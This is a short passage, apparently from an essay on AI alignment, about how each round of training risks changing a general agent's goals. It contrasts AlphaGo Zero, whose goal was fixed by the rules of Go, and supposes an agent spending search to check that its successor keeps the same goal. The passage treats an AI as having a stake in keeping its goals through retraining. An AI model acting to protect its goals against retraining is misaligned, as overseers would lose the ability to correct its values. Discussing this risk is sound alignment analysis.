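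Each round of training changes the weights, so it again puts the agent's goals at risk. AlphaGo Zero avoided this risk because the rules of Go determined the winner, and no change to the network could alter those rules. A general agent would have to rely on its own value estimate, or someone else's, to check that its successor still had the same goal. It might reasonably use a lot of search for that one decision, where compute per task matters little, but the result would be only as reliable as the estimate used to judge the successor.
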